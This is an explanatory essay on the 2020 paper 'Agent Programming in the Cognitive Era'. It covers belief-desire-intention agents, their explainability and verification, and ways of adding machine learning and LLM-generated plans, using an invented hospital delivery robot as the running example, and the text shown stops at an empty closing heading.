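# "Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" (2020): the case for combining programmed agents with machine learning

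## What the paper argues, and how a belief-desire-intention agent works

*Agent programming in the cognitive era* (2020) is a viewpoint paper about how to build autonomous systems, which can operate without human intervention. Its authors, Rafael Bordini, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Koen Hindriks, Brian Logan and Alessandro Ricci, work on agent-oriented programming, in which programmers write software as agents with beliefs, goals and plans, usually in a special-purpose language. They argue that such languages will still matter as machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data or experience, takes over more of the work programmers used to do by hand. Most of the paper is about language design. The authors' main reasons for keeping programmed agents are explainability, verification and trust, but they discuss these in only a few paragraphs.

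### The dispute over the "Cognitive Era"

The title uses the phrase "cognitive era", which IBM promoted in the 2010s. In 2011 the company's question-answering computer, Watson, beat two former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *Smart Machines*, a book about IBM's research, Kelly and Hamm (2013) saw that win as an early step into a third period of computing, after the mechanical tabulators of the nineteenth century and the programmable computers of the 1940s onwards. They objected that ordinary programming requires a person to settle every step and scenario in advance, and that the world changes too fast for this. In the new period people would set objectives and "teach" the machines, which would work out the details as they learned. Kelly made the same point in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an essay for the Computing Research Association, where he described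 cognitive systems as learning from experience "rather than being explicitly programmed".

Bordini and colleagues summarise this view as the claim that developers will train intelligent systems instead of programming them. Kelly and Hamm, the only people the paper names for this view, made a somewhat weaker claim. They expected that people would "still sometimes" program cognitive systems with if-then rules, and that old and new kinds of computer would often work side by side in hybrid systems. They also had decision aids in mind more than robots. Kelly denied in his essay that cognitive computing involves machine autonomy, and said the systems were there to help people understand things and make decisions.

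The psychologist Gary Marcus takes the other side. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he listed ten problems with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and concluded that other techniques must supplement it to reach artificial general intelligence. Some of the ten concern abilities, and those criticisms no longer hold up well. For example, Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on commonsense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which language models now answer easily.

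The two complaints about engineering matter more here. A trained network has millions or billions of parameters without the readable labels that programmers give to variables, so developers have little to help them work out why it produced a particular output. It is also fairly easy to get a learned system working in limited circumstances but hard to guarantee that it will work in others, which becomes a serious problem when it is part of a larger system. As a remedy, Marcus favoured combining deep learning, which is good at classifying what a system perceives, with symbolic AI, which handles inference and abstraction well but has often proved brittle by itself. Bordini and colleagues propose agent programming as the symbolic half, though nothing in Marcus's argument singles it out.

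### The thesis in four steps

The five authors worked at PUCRS in Porto Alegre, Sorbonne Université, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the University of Nottingham and the University of Bologna. They wrote the paper for the 20th-anniversary issue of the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, and it appeared online on 12 May 2020. A three-page version, *Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era* (2021), followed at the AAMAS conference in May 2021. They say they write from the perspective of one research community, centred on the Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS) workshop, and several of them have published on the tools they discuss. The paper bases its argument on a survey of earlier work and reports no new experiments.

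Their subject is the most common family of agent languages, which rests on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent chooses among plans according to its current beliefs and goals, and commits to the plans it has chosen. The argument about these languages has four steps:

1. BDI languages have strengths that learned agents lack. Bordini and colleagues mention quicker development and robust behaviour that fits the situation, but the advantage they call critical is that people can understand and verify a BDI agent more easily than an agent with a learned program.
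2. The languages also have serious gaps. Existing platforms choose among plans that a developer has written and give some help when a plan fails, and they leave most of the harder reasoning to the developer.
3. AI techniques, among them machine learning and automated planning, can fill those gaps.
4. The BDI structure can keep the enlarged agent intelligible, because a developer can fix by hand how the agent pursues some goals and let it learn or plan its way to others.

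The argument depends heavily on its last step, which is a research proposal and not a result. "Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" says that running the agent's own deliberation on BDI lines "has the potential" to carry intelligibility over to the added AI. The authors are more confident about the long run, and expect belief, goal and intention to remain a fruitful framework for research for at least another twenty years.

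### From a theory of intention to a programming language

The belief-desire-intention model began in philosophy. Michael Bratman's 1987 book on intention and practical reason starts from the fact that people do not reconsider all their options at every moment. Someone who wants to reach a goal commits to a course of action, and Bratman called this commitment an intention. The person then rules out goals and plans that conflict with it, and reconsiders only when their goals or surroundings change significantly. This is an attractive design for a machine with limited time to think, because an agent that constantly reconsidered everything might never finish anything.

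The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1987, was arguably the first working version of the BDI approach. Rao and Georgeff (1995) replied to decision theorists who doubted that an agent needs all three attitudes, to sociologists who doubted that three are enough, and to system builders who saw little practical use in the logics theorists had developed for BDI agents. They also described a practical interpreter and OASIS, an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport.

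A year later Anand Rao reduced PRS to a small language called AgentSpeak(L). He left out several features, including the facilities for customising the agent's deliberation, and added Prolog-style logical inference over beliefs. AgentSpeak(L) had an exact definition of what each program does but, at first, no software to run it. Jason, its best-known descendant, is an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak. Its developers have maintained it since the 2020 paper and released version 3.3 in February 2024, according to the release notes of Jason (2024). PRS is also still used, mainly in robotics, where PRS-based systems took first and second place in logistics competitions shortly before 2020.

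### What the agent consists of

A *belief* is a piece of information that the agent stores about its environment or itself. Developers call it a belief rather than knowledge because it may be false. Some languages attach details to a belief, such as its source or how certain it is.

*Goals* come in three kinds. An achievement goal is a state of the environment to bring about, such as a parcel being in room 12. A maintenance goal is a state to preserve, such as a battery charge above some level. A procedural goal is a course of action to carry out, such as patrolling the corridor. Not every language offers all three. AgentSpeak(L), for example, dropped maintenance goals.

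A *plan* is a recipe, normally written beforehand by the developer, with a head and a body. The head contains a *trigger*, which is a pattern for the events the plan responds to (a new goal or a change in beliefs), and a *context condition*, which must be true for the plan to apply. The body is a list of steps, each of which may be a basic action, a test of whether some condition holds, or a sub-goal. Sub-goals give the approach much of its flexibility because they specify what to achieve but not how. The agent picks a plan for a sub-goal only when it reaches that step, based on its beliefs at that point. The agent's plans form its plan library, which makes up its program together with its initial beliefs and goals.

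An *intention* is a course of action to which the agent has committed. It exists only while the program runs, and most platforms store it as a stack of partly executed plans. The plan for the original goal is at the bottom. When that plan reaches a sub-goal, the interpreter (the software that runs the agent) puts a plan for the sub-goal on top, works through it and then returns to the plan underneath. An agent can hold several intentions at once and advance them in turn. Hindriks's language GOAL has no explicit intentions, which makes its cycle simpler.

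### The sense, plan and act phases

The interpreter repeats one loop for as long as the agent runs. The loop always has three phases, though the details vary between languages.

In the *sense* phase, the agent updates its beliefs and goals using input from its sensors (called *percepts*), messages from users or other agents, and the effects of the previous cycle. Each change, such as dropping a goal at a user's request or adding a sub-goal posted by a plan step, counts as an event.

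In the *plan* phase the interpreter decides how the intentions should change in response. Despite the name, this usually involves no planning in the sense of inventing a sequence of actions. For a new goal or sub-goal the interpreter narrows down the library:

- It collects the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches the event.
- From these it keeps the *applicable* plans, those whose context condition is true according to the current beliefs.
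- It *selects* one applicable plan and adds it to the intentions, either as a new intention or on top of the stack that posted the sub-goal.

Unless the developer customises the selection, it may simply depend on the order of the plans in the program. In the plan phase, the interpreter can also suspend an intention whose goal is temporarily unachievable, delete one whose goal has become impossible, or replace a failed plan with another plan for the same goal.

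In the *act* phase, the interpreter selects one or more intentions and executes one or a few steps of the plan on top of each. The loop then starts again, and the agent perceives the results in the next sense phase.

A classical AI planner searches for a complete sequence of actions before the agent moves, on the assumption that neither the goals nor the environment will change in the meantime. A BDI agent chooses its actions as it goes, so it copes better with a changing world but can commit to a first step without having checked that the later ones will work.

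### An invented example: the delivery robot

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy on the ground floor to a ward one floor up. (The robot and its program are made up for illustration.) It has three yes/no beliefs: the lift is working, the ramp is clear, and the battery has enough charge for the climb up the ramp. All three are true at the start. Its library contains two plans, here in the style of AgentSpeak:

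```
lift_working.
ramp_clear.
battery_sufficient.

+!deliver(medicine) : lift_working
   <- go_to(lift);
      ride_lift(first_floor);
      go_to(ward);
      hand_over(medicine).

+!deliver(medicine) : ramp_clear & battery_sufficient
   <- go_to(ramp);
      climb_ramp;
      go_to(ward);
      hand_over(medicine).
```

The first three lines are the initial beliefs. In each plan, the trigger `+!deliver(medicine)` matches the event of acquiring the goal to deliver medicine. The context condition is between the colon and the arrow, with `&` meaning "and". The body follows the arrow, and its steps run in order. The first plan therefore means that when the agent has a goal to deliver medicine and the lift is working, it goes to the lift, rides it to the first floor, goes to the ward and hands the medicine over.

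A nurse sends a request. In the sense phase, the interpreter adds the goal `deliver(medicine)`, which produces an event. Both plans are relevant because their triggers match the event, and both are applicable because all three beliefs are true. This robot takes the first applicable plan in the program, so the interpreter creates an intention that contains the lift plan. In the act phase, the interpreter executes the plan's first step, and the robot drives to the lift.

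While the robot is on its way, the lift breaks down and its controller sends a message reporting the fault. In the next sense phase, the interpreter deletes the belief `lift_working`. The lift plan continues anyway, because AgentSpeak checks a plan's context condition only when choosing the plan, and the loss of this belief doesn't trigger either plan in the library. When the robot reaches the lift doors, the interpreter tries the second step, `ride_lift(first_floor)`, and the action fails.

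The failure is a new event. The interpreter aborts the lift plan, but the goal remains, so it looks for another way to achieve it. Both plans are still relevant. Because `lift_working` is now missing, the lift plan is not applicable, but both of the ramp plan's conditions hold. The interpreter selects the ramp plan, and over the following cycles the robot drives to the ramp, climbs it, goes to the ward and hands over the medicine. The stack is then empty and the intention is complete.

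Many BDI languages make this second attempt automatically. In Jason, the developer has to write another plan that is triggered when the goal fails.

Now suppose someone has also left a bed on the ramp. Both plans are still relevant, but neither is applicable, so the delivery fails. There may be a good route through the next building, but no plan in the library includes it, and the BDI platforms that Bordini and colleagues reviewed gave the robot no way to work out a new plan itself.

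## Are programmed agents easier to explain and verify?

Three beliefs and one goal in the delivery robot's memory explain why it switched from the lift to the ramp. Bordini and colleagues base their case for programmed agents on this kind of transparency. They compare BDI agents with learned ones on intelligibility and verification, but when they claim faster development with fewer errors, they are comparing BDI languages with ordinary languages such as C++ and Java.

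### Answering "why did you do that?"

The argument about intelligibility goes back to Bratman. People explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and use each other's intentions to predict what they will do next. A machine that actually acts on intentions should therefore be easy to understand. Users should also be able to question it fairly easily, because its interpreter already stores the goals, beliefs and plans needed to answer them.

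Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes one way to produce the answers. Winikoff treats the program as a tree, in which goals branch into the plans that could achieve them and plans branch into their steps. An explanation is a set of factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a *valuing* (a preference for one option over another). The algorithm works up the tree from the action being explained, collecting the goals that the action served and the conditions that had to hold for the agent to reach it. Wherever the agent had a choice, it also collects the conditions that ruled out the other options, or the preference by which the agent chose.

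Suppose a nurse asks the robot why it climbed the ramp. The algorithm's answer includes the goal, to deliver the medicine by the ramp, and the two beliefs in the ramp plan's context condition, that the ramp was clear and that the battery had enough charge. The lift plan comes earlier in the program, so the robot would have taken it if it could. The algorithm therefore adds that the robot no longer believed the lift was working. As long as the robot logs its beliefs at each choice, this answer gives the real cause, because the interpreter tested exactly these beliefs when it picked the plan.

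The robot's explanation is worse if the nurse asks why it first set off for the lift when both routes were open. It did so because the lift plan comes first in the file. The developer presumably had a reason for that order, such as speed or saving the battery, but the program doesn't contain it, and Winikoff's algorithm can report it only if the developer has added it to the tree. So an ordinary BDI program is good for explaining which options were open, but often poor for explaining why the agent preferred one of them.

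Explanations can also get long. In Winikoff's main example, an agent can fetch coffee from the office kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop, and it needs a staff card for the kitchen. The full explanation of why it picked up its own card has six factors, including the fact that the colleague, Ann, was not in her office. But people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation, of why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, needs only two factors, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that the contrastive ones were significantly shorter.

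Other researchers are less sure that explanation is easy. Dennis and Oren, in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (2021), write that the root cause of a BDI agent's action is often hard to understand. They propose a dialogue in which two participants gradually reveal their versions of what happened until they find where the versions differ. *AgentSpeaX*, a paper for the 2026 EMAS workshop, objects that this and a similar method need extra machinery that runs alongside the agent and does not work directly from its execution. The objection matters because the main attraction of a BDI explanation is that it comes from the same data as the decision.

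### What users made of the explanations

The studies that Bordini and colleagues cite for intelligibility include a small one from 2010, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues. Hindriks worked on both papers. In the study, 30 people rated the usefulness and naturalness of explanations for 11 actions of an agent that cooked pancakes. Ten people saw explanations that gave the goal directly above the action in the agent's tree of goals, beliefs and actions, ten saw the belief that had made the action possible, and ten saw the next goal or action. Explanations by goal did slightly better on average, but the best type varied with the action, and not in the way the researchers had predicted. When the participants composed their own explanations from the elements of the tree, every action seemed to need at least one element besides its goal.

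In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, published the same year, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer asked 20 trainees which of four kinds of explanation they found most useful, and used the results to discuss the conditions each kind suits.

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) tested the approach they and colleagues had proposed in *Why Bad Coffee?*. They asked respondents, recruited mainly among students and through social media, to imagine that a phone assistant had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home, and then to rank five explanations. The favourite combined beliefs (no bicycle was available and the user had money for the bus) with a valuing (the bus was faster than walking, and the assistant assumed speed mattered most to the user). Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation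 by about eleven, and including beliefs roughly doubled them.

The two least popular explanations contained only beliefs, or only beliefs and desires. This is a problem for the claim about intelligibility, because BDI programs normally store beliefs and goals. Winikoff and Sidorenko had to extend the standard model to represent valuings.

They also found a moderate correlation (0.46, among 74 respondents) between trust in the assistant and trust in technology generally. They were encouraged that it wasn't higher, since this leaves room for explanations to affect trust. But the correlation doesn't show that explanations do affect trust, and the 2026 experiment gives some reason for doubt. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and that these answers raised trust and perceived understanding. However, giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none,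 and in some situations a full explanation did worse.

These studies compare ways of explaining a BDI agent with each other or with no explanation. None compares a BDI agent with a learned one, although Bordini and colleagues' claim is about that comparison. In their three-page version, they cite five works to support intelligibility and verifiability together. One is the pancake study, one is about model checking, and the other three are about simulation and the modelling of human behaviour. The best argument for intelligibility is still the mechanism itself, which lets an investigator look up which beliefs led to a choice. That is probably more useful to a developer or an accident inquiry than to a nurse waiting for medicine.

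### Faster development

The productivity claim has the least support. Bordini and colleagues cite one conference paper for it, in which Benfield, Hendrickson and Galanti (2006) made, in the words of their title, "a strong business case for multiagent technology". A business case from 2006 is weak evidence about how quickly people can write software now. Bordini and colleagues also qualify the claim, reporting that adapting the default cycle for advanced applications often takes significant effort.

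### Proving what an agent will do

Testing an agent covers only the cases a developer runs, whereas model checking covers every case. The developer describes the system, states a property that should always hold, and has a program search all the states the system can reach for a run that breaks the property. Any such run is a counterexample the developer can study. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every possible run.

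Dennis, Fisher, Bordini and colleagues built what they describe in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011) as the first comprehensive model-checking system for BDI languages. They extended Java PathFinder, an existing model checker for Java programs, and wrote a toolkit for building interpreters that it could check. They also added operators for beliefs, goals and intentions to the language in which developers state properties, so a developer can check why an agent acts as well as what it does. In one of their auction examples, they proved that the agent with the highest bid eventually believes it has won.

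The delivery robot's program is small enough to check by hand. The property to prove is that the robot never chooses the lift plan while it believes the lift is broken. Its three yes/no beliefs give eight possible belief states. In the four where `lift_working` is true, the robot chooses the lift. In the other four, it chooses the ramp in the one state where the ramp is clear and the battery is sufficient, and has no applicable plan in the remaining three, so the property holds.

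The program fails a slightly stronger property, that the robot never *tries to ride* the lift while believing it broken. The robot did this when the lift broke down after the robot had chosen its plan. To find this run, a model checker has to track the robot's place in its plan as well as its beliefs. The robot may have no plan under way or be at any of four steps in either of two plans. These nine positions and the eight belief states give at most 72 combinations, which a computer can search instantly. The developer learns from the search that the program needs another plan to react when the robot stops believing that the lift works.

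Neither result shows that the robot's beliefs are true. If a learned vision system classifies the ramp as clear when a bed is blocking it, the robot will select the ramp plan, as the proof allows, and drive into the bed. The proof covers how the robot chooses a plan based on its beliefs, but accidents can also begin when it forms beliefs about the world, a step for which developers of modern robots often use machine learning.

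Bordini and colleagues go too far when they write of guarantees that an agent "will behave correctly in all circumstances", because a model checker covers only the properties someone has specified, in the circumstances the model includes. They also need better support for the contrast they draw with learned policies, for which they say formal guarantees are unavailable. The source they cite is Marcus's general critique of deep learning, which is not a study of verification.

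"Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" describes such guarantees, in a single sentence, as key to engineering trustworthy AI. This part of the paper also has one sentence on ethics, which states that transparent programs make it easier for agents to reason about the ethical side of their decisions. The paper doesn't explain how an agent would do this. To prove that a robot respects patients' privacy, for example, a developer would first have to turn privacy into a statement about beliefs, goals and actions, which may well be the hardest part of the job.

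### Too many runs to test

An objection to the claim about verification comes from within the field. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many different runs a BDI program allows, on the reasoning that a thorough set of tests should include every one. They assumed a regular tree in which every goal has *j* applicable plans and every plan above the bottom level has *k* sub-goals. If nothing fails, the number of successful runs for a goal at the top of a tree with *d* levels of goals is

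```
n(d) = j × n(d − 1)^k,   with n(0) = 1
```

The agent has to achieve all *k* sub-goals of a plan, so the numbers of ways to achieve each one multiply. It needs only one of the *j* plans for a goal, so the numbers of ways to carry out each plan add up. With two plans per goal and two sub-goals per plan, there are 2 successful runs at depth 1, 8 at depth 2, 128 at depth 3 and 32,768 at depth 4.

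These numbers leave out failure, which turned out to matter far more than Winikoff and Cranefield had expected. The delivery robot has two plans of four actions each, and under their counting method it can try either plan first. If the robot gives up after one failure, there are 2 successful runs and 8 failed ones, since either plan can fail at any of its four steps. If it tries the other plan instead, there are 10 successful runs: the 2 from before, and 8 in which the first plan fails and the second works. There are also 32 runs in which both plans fail, so the total rises from 10 to 42.

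Retrying after failures adds far more possible runs in a larger program. The depth-3 tree has only 62 actions if each plan has one action before, between and after its sub-goals, and one action if it has no sub-goals. Retrying raises its number of successful runs from 128 to about 6.3 trillion, and another 18 trillion runs fail. Winikoff and Cranefield admit that regular trees are unrealistic, so they also analysed a workflow that Daimler had built with BDI agents. It had 57 goals, and failure handling raised its number of successful runs from 294,912 to between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions each plan contains.

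Retrying after a failure makes these programs hard to test, but it also makes them robust. Suppose a tree has three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and three levels of goals, and each action has a 5% chance of failing. The top goal then fails 72% of the time without retries and 0.8% of the time with them. "Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" lists the larger "behaviour space" of BDI programs among their advantages, since programmers get it for little effort, but does not mention there that someone has to check it.

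Covering every run is a very strict standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeats the analysis with a much weaker one, which only requires the tests to follow every branch at least once. The tree with trillions of runs then needs 141 tests, which is quite feasible. An ordinary program of the same size needs at most 62, or 122 if it contains a realistic share of error-handling code. BDI programs were harder to test in most, but not all, of the cases Winikoff compared. Winikoff also notes that following every branch is generally considered a minimum, and that the stricter standard may suit agents better because their behaviour depends on what has already happened to them.

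Proof can partly overcome this objection. When two runs reach the same state, the same things can happen afterwards, so a model checker explores them only once. A program with trillions of runs may have far fewer states to check.

There can still be too many states to check. When Dennis and colleagues added agents to their examples, the number of states grew exponentially, and they worked with no more than about six agents. In one example, two robots cleared two pieces of rubbish from a five-by-five grid. Checking one property of it took nine hours, for only 23,655 states. Much of that delay came from the tool, since an earlier version of the same example, translated for the model checker Spin, had taken 65 seconds for 333,413 states. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and Webster later exported their models to Spin and another checker, Prism,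 to make checking more efficient.

The nine-hour figure is about fifteen years old, so it shouldn't count for much today. The exponential growth is a more lasting problem, because a faster computer can handle only a few more agents. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real-world use.

### When part of the agent is learned

So far the agent's program has been entirely handwritten, but Bordini and colleagues want to add learning to it. They accept that a learning component may learn the wrong behaviour, but argue that this is a general problem with learning and that developers should deal with it inside the learning component, not in the agent program.

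How well this works depends on what the learned component does. Suppose it chooses between applicable plans, instead of the robot always taking the first in the file. It can still choose only plans whose context conditions are true. However badly it has learned, the robot can't choose the lift while believing it is broken, so the proof still holds. The robot might take the ramp when the lift would have been quicker, and its only explanation might be that a network gave the ramp a higher score. Still, this is a good result for the BDI approach, because the handwritten conditions limit the harm that bad learning can do.

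The proof no longer holds if the component learns the context conditions themselves, which Bordini and colleagues also suggest. If it trains during a year in which the lift never breaks down, it could drop `lift_working` from the lift plan because the condition made no difference in training. The robot could then choose a lift that it believes to be broken. The developer can run the model checker again after each change if the learned condition is a readable logical rule, but that check is much harder if the condition is a large neural network.

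An error by the vision system gives the agent a false belief. The obvious remedy is a better vision system, and to that extent the reply is right. But the agent program can help too, for example with a plan that calls a porter when the vision system is unsure whether the ramp is clear. The paper's survey includes a version of AgentSpeak with probabilistic beliefs, which would suit such a plan. A developer who writes one is handling the vision system's mistakes in the agent program, although Bordini and colleagues say the problem does not belong there.

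"Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" is more cautious later on. It leaves open for research the question of which methods could specify and certify the behaviour of agents that rely heavily on AI for their decisions.

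## Two ways to put learning and planning into the agent

The delivery robot with a broken lift and a blocked ramp is stuck because BDI platforms do little more than select ready-made plans and help after a failure. Logan, a co-author of the 2020 paper, had already pointed out in *An Agent Programming Manifesto* (2016) that these two features suffice only for fairly simple agents. Such an agent's plans must never interfere with each other. It accepts every new goal for which it has an applicable plan, and it drops a goal only after trying every applicable plan.

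For anything more sophisticated, the developer has to write extra code, often in a different language. In Jason, for example, developers have to use Java to write a better method of choosing plans or intentions. Logan thought so few people used BDI languages partly because these languages left the hardest parts of an agent to conventional programming. In a 2014 survey that Logan cites, only about 10% of 46 mature agent applications clearly used a BDI platform.

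Logan listed six decisions that an agent with several goals has to make, and Bordini and colleagues repeat the list as a target for research:

- which plan to adopt when more than one applies
- which intention to run next
- what to do when intentions interfere with each other
- how to judge how far an intention has got
- how to respond when a plan or intention stops making progress
- when to give up on a goal or try a different approach

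The third decision can cause trouble even for the delivery robot. Suppose it also has to fetch linen from the basement, and it advances its two intentions in turn, one step at a time, as most BDI languages do by default. It takes the lift up to the first floor for the medicine, then down to the basement for the linen, and then tries to drive to the ward, which is now two floors above it. Each plan would have worked by itself, but the developer can't easily prevent the clash with a context condition, because in most BDI languages the agent has no beliefs about its own intentions.

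### Earlier attempts

Researchers had been working on these gaps for years before 2020, and the paper surveys examples from every phase of the cycle. In the sense phase, Silva and Gluz added probabilistic beliefs to AgentSpeak using a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of one fact depends on others. A robot could then treat the ramp as 80% likely to be clear and lower that figure when it detects a crowd in the corridor.

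In the plan phase, Guerra-Hernández, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues worked on agents that learn the context conditions of their plans. These agents used examples of success and failure to build a logical decision tree, a series of tests that predicts when a plan can succeed. Such a tree is readable, unlike a neural network.

Yao and Logan used Monte Carlo tree search for the act phase. This method simulates many possible continuations, partly at random, and favours the next step that leads to the best results. For the robot with two errands, the simulations would show that the medicine has to reach the ward before the lift goes down again. But the search needs a description of what each action does, which ordinary AgentSpeak programs don't contain.

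Other groups connected agents to classical planners, which can find plans that the developer never wrote. But by 2020, little of this research had reached the standard versions of BDI platforms. Bordini and colleagues also found the work rather ad hoc, with researchers mostly studying one aspect of an agent at a time. They therefore asked more generally where in the agent the AI should go.

### AI as a service

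The easier way, which the paper calls AI as a service, is to keep learning and planning outside the agent. The agent treats an AI system as part of its environment, like a door or a lift. It sends a request by performing an action and receives the result as a percept, which becomes a belief. The delivery robot could send a photograph of the ramp to an image-recognition service and form the belief `ramp_clear` from the result. The BDI cycle doesn't change, so developers can use existing platforms and methods. They only have to decide when to call the service and write plans that use the answer.

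Bordini and colleagues see three difficulties. The service may need large amounts of raw data, such as video, which agent platforms may not handle well. It may return *control information*, meaning advice about which plan to adopt or which intention to run, which doesn't fit easily among beliefs about the world. And because the agent must call the service from a plan step, the approach is better suited to already trained systems than to those that learn as the agent works. A learning system would need feedback on the outcome of each choice, so the developer would presumably have to add reporting steps throughout the program.

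The difficulty with control information can sometimes be overcome. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes a Jason agent, built by Montagna and colleagues in 2021, that receives suggested actions from a decision tree as beliefs. The agent either follows the suggestions or relies on knowledge encoded by experts. This works if the developer knows in advance where advice will be useful and writes plans for accepting or rejecting it, but it doesn't give the agent a general way to make the six decisions.

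Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026), in *astra-langchain4j*, tried the service approach with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on text and can produce language, code and plans. They wrote a library for ASTRA, another descendant of AgentSpeak. The developer writes a prompt template with gaps, which the library fills, if necessary by turning the agent's current beliefs into sentences. A second template extracts the answer from the model's reply so that later steps in the plan can use it. Collier and colleagues found all of this easy and needed only a few lines of code to connect a model.

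The results were much less encouraging. In one experiment, agents played noughts and crosses against a simple program that always takes the first free square. An agent that prompted GPT-4o mini for the best move lost consistently, and one that used Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better. GPT-4o mini sometimes returned a square that was already occupied.

Collier and colleagues then added a second prompt to check whether the proposed move was good. The model sometimes rejected moves that would have stopped the opponent from winning, and the agent sometimes got stuck because the model had rejected every available move. Another version first used a prompt to check whether the player was in danger of losing, then chose its next prompt accordingly. At one point this agent consistently beat the simple program, but it started losing again when they ran the same code on a later day.

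They had a similar experience with toy blocks. Asking for one action at a time gave bad results. The model sometimes worked out which block to pick up first, but then struggled to choose a suitable second move. Asking for the whole sequence worked for a tower of blocks a, b and c, but for a tower of b, a and d the model returned much the same plan.

Collier and colleagues concluded that LLMs are inconsistent decision makers and poor at complex reasoning. That fairly describes what they saw, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small models from 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them. A better model also isn't the only way to prevent the illegal moves. The agent already had a belief describing the board, so a short handwritten test could have rejected any move to an occupied square. With AI as a service, the developer has to think of such tests.

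### Embedded AI

The paper's other approach, embedded AI, uses AI to replace or extend part of the agent's architecture or cycle, for example to learn which applicable plan works best or to manage conflicts between intentions. This should leave the programmer with less to do. Bordini and colleagues want a simpler language in which developers supply strategy, advice and norms, and the agent "does the right thing" without detailed instructions.

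"Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" doesn't specify which AI techniques should go where, and suggests that the answer probably depends partly on the application. One option is a set of interchangeable components. Another is to let developers write plans about the agent's own decision-making. A delivery robot might have one such plan for running a tree search when it has time to spare, and another for finishing the current delivery when its battery is low. It would choose between them based on its beliefs, as it does with any other plans, so it could explain the choice in the same way. The aim is to keep the agent intelligible after adding AI to it.

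Since then, researchers have concentrated on planning. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers on machine learning in BDI and BDI-like agents. They classed 62 as work on planning, and 51 of those involved generating new plans. Only three papers dealt with filtering, the step in which an agent discards options that are unrealistic or conflict with its existing intentions. Half of the papers used LLMs, but only a few of the LLM planners produced plans in the strict symbolic format that a BDI interpreter needs.

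### An LLM that writes the missing plan

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues used an LLM to write AgentSpeak plans while the agent was running. The agent added these plans to its library for later use. Alessandro Ricci co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 paper.

An agent can call the LLM to generate a plan in two ways. The developer can put a `generate_plan` action into an ordinary plan, which is close to AI as a service. Or the interpreter can call the LLM automatically whenever the agent has no applicable plan for an event, where a normal BDI agent would fail. The delivery robot would have no applicable plan when it found the lift broken and the ramp blocked.

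The interpreter then assembles a prompt. Part of it describes the agent's situation: the goal, the actions, goals and beliefs the agent knows about, and what it currently believes and is trying to do. The rest is fixed and explains what a BDI agent is, how AgentSpeak works and what kind of answer the LLM should give. Ciatto and colleagues rely on meaningful names and on short plain-English descriptions that the programmer writes alongside the code. A classical planner would instead need a formal statement of each action's preconditions and effects.

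They set four constraints on the answer:

- No two plans may have both the same trigger and the same context condition.
- The plans should reuse goals and beliefs the agent already has, where these help.
- They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
- They must not contain actions the agent doesn't know.

The LLM replies in a fixed layout, with separate headings for the event, the conditions and the operations, so an ordinary parser can turn the text into plans. Because a reply may take many seconds, Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so the agent can carry on with its other work.

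Their example is an agent on a grid that has the goal of reaching home but no plan for it. The agent can move one square in any of eight directions, and it perceives only the squares around it. A good answer, they suggest, would contain three plans, which look like this with the variables renamed:

```
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).

+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D)
   <- move(D).

+!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _)
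   <- ?random_free_dir(D);
      move(D);
      !reach(X).
```

The capital letters stand for any object and any direction, so the plans would work for objects other than home. If the object is on the agent's square, the agent does nothing. If it is on a neighbouring square, the agent moves there. Otherwise the agent picks a free direction at random, moves one square and tries again. The agent has no plan yet for picking a direction, so the interpreter calls the LLM a second time, and the example continues with a plan that returns a direction `D` for which the agent believes `free(D)`.

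This last plan has a flaw that Ciatto and colleagues don't mention. An interpreter such as Jason takes the first matching belief it finds, so the choice wouldn't be random, although the goal's name suggests it would be. The agent could go back and forth between the same few squares. The plan follows the syntax and satisfies all four constraints, so a quick reader could easily miss the problem.

Ciatto and colleagues tested the automatic version on this one task, with five runs for each of four models:

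| Model | Success rate | Plans per run | New goals per run | New beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The experiment shows that an LLM can write working BDI plans from names and descriptions alone. It is far too small to rank the four models, which newer ones have since superseded. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 differ by a single run, and a model with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed in all five runs about one time in six.

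The quality of the plans didn't closely match the success rate. All of Gemini's plans used variables, which should make them reusable, but they got the agent home only once. GPT-4.1 always succeeded, even though about once per run its plans used an existing goal in a way that didn't match the goal's description. A developer who looked only at whether the agent got home would have missed these differences in quality.

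### Controlled adaptation

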